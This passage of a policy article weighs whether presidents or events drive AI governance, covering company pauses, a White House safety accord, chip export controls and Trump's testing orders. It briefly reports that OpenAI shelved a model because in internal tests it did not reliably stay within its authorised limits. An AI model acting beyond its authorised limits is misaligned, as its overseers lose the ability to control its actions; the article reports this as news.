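| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and operation of its most capable models with software tools | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
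| September | OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

The government's interventions affected models that were finished or nearly finished, while the companies' pauses extended to training, where the president has no general power to give orders. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

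The pauses came before the White House accord of 29 September, so the accord did not cause them, though the companies may have acted partly to avoid lawsuits or stricter rules. A company that pauses voluntarily can also end the pause, and may want to if a competitor is catching up.

### Three tests for a decision

The first test of a leader's decision is whether anyone behaved differently because of it. The Commerce Department's letter passes easily, since Anthropic switched off Fable 5 after it and added safeguards before the model returned. The September accord can be tested at the end of December, its deadline for hiring outside auditors. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes it as a "nonbinding accord".

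Some effects of a decision can also last after it is reversed. The repeal of Biden's 2023 order ended the reporting duty, but the testing office and its agreements with developers remained.

A leader's decision also changes less when the people it affects have a substitute. Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips rented them in South-East Asia, so the controls took less computing power from Chinese developers than the number of chips kept out of China would indicate.

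### The case that leaders matter greatly

Trump's choices on chip exports are hard to explain by circumstances alone. He blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 but was allowing sales of the much faster H200 by that December. The statute, the rivalry with China and the president had not changed, so a different choice was clearly possible. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reported that he also cancelled the signing of the order on model testing in May 2026, while the AI companies were still discussing its terms, because he "didn't like certain aspects" of it.

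Jones and Olken's results suggest that leaders should matter most in areas like these, where few people can block a president. Fast growth makes these decisions matter more. On the simple model, a decision that delays a developer by a year leaves it with a fifth of the compute it would otherwise have had. If AI systems soon do much of the research on their successors, it could also become much harder to catch up with a developer that is a few months ahead.

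Averages may also miss the most important decisions. Most orders change little, but a president might one day have a few hours to decide whether to try to stop a dangerous model. Two presidents could choose very differently, and researchers studying ordinary years would not see the difference.

### The case that they mostly follow events

Twelve days after cancelling the May signing, Trump signed an order that Tech Policy Press called nearly identical to the earlier draft. His administration had opposed this kind of oversight until developers built models that were unusually good at hacking. Another president would probably also have felt pressure to respond to those models.

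The Biden and Trump administrations' policies were also more alike than their speeches. Both offered federal land for data centres, restricted chip exports and relied on voluntary agreements to test models. Trump rescinded Biden's worldwide chip rule, known as the AI Diffusion rule, then issued one that lawyers nicknamed "AI Diffusion 2.0". In Britain, Labour promised binding rules for frontier developers but had still not introduced them more than two years after taking office.

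On this view, presidents mostly adjust the details, often under pressure from the companies they want to influence. The June order set a review period of 30 days instead of 90. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the shorter period "the AI industry's latest victory". A president less sympathetic to the industry might have kept the 90 days, but developers could still have refused the review.
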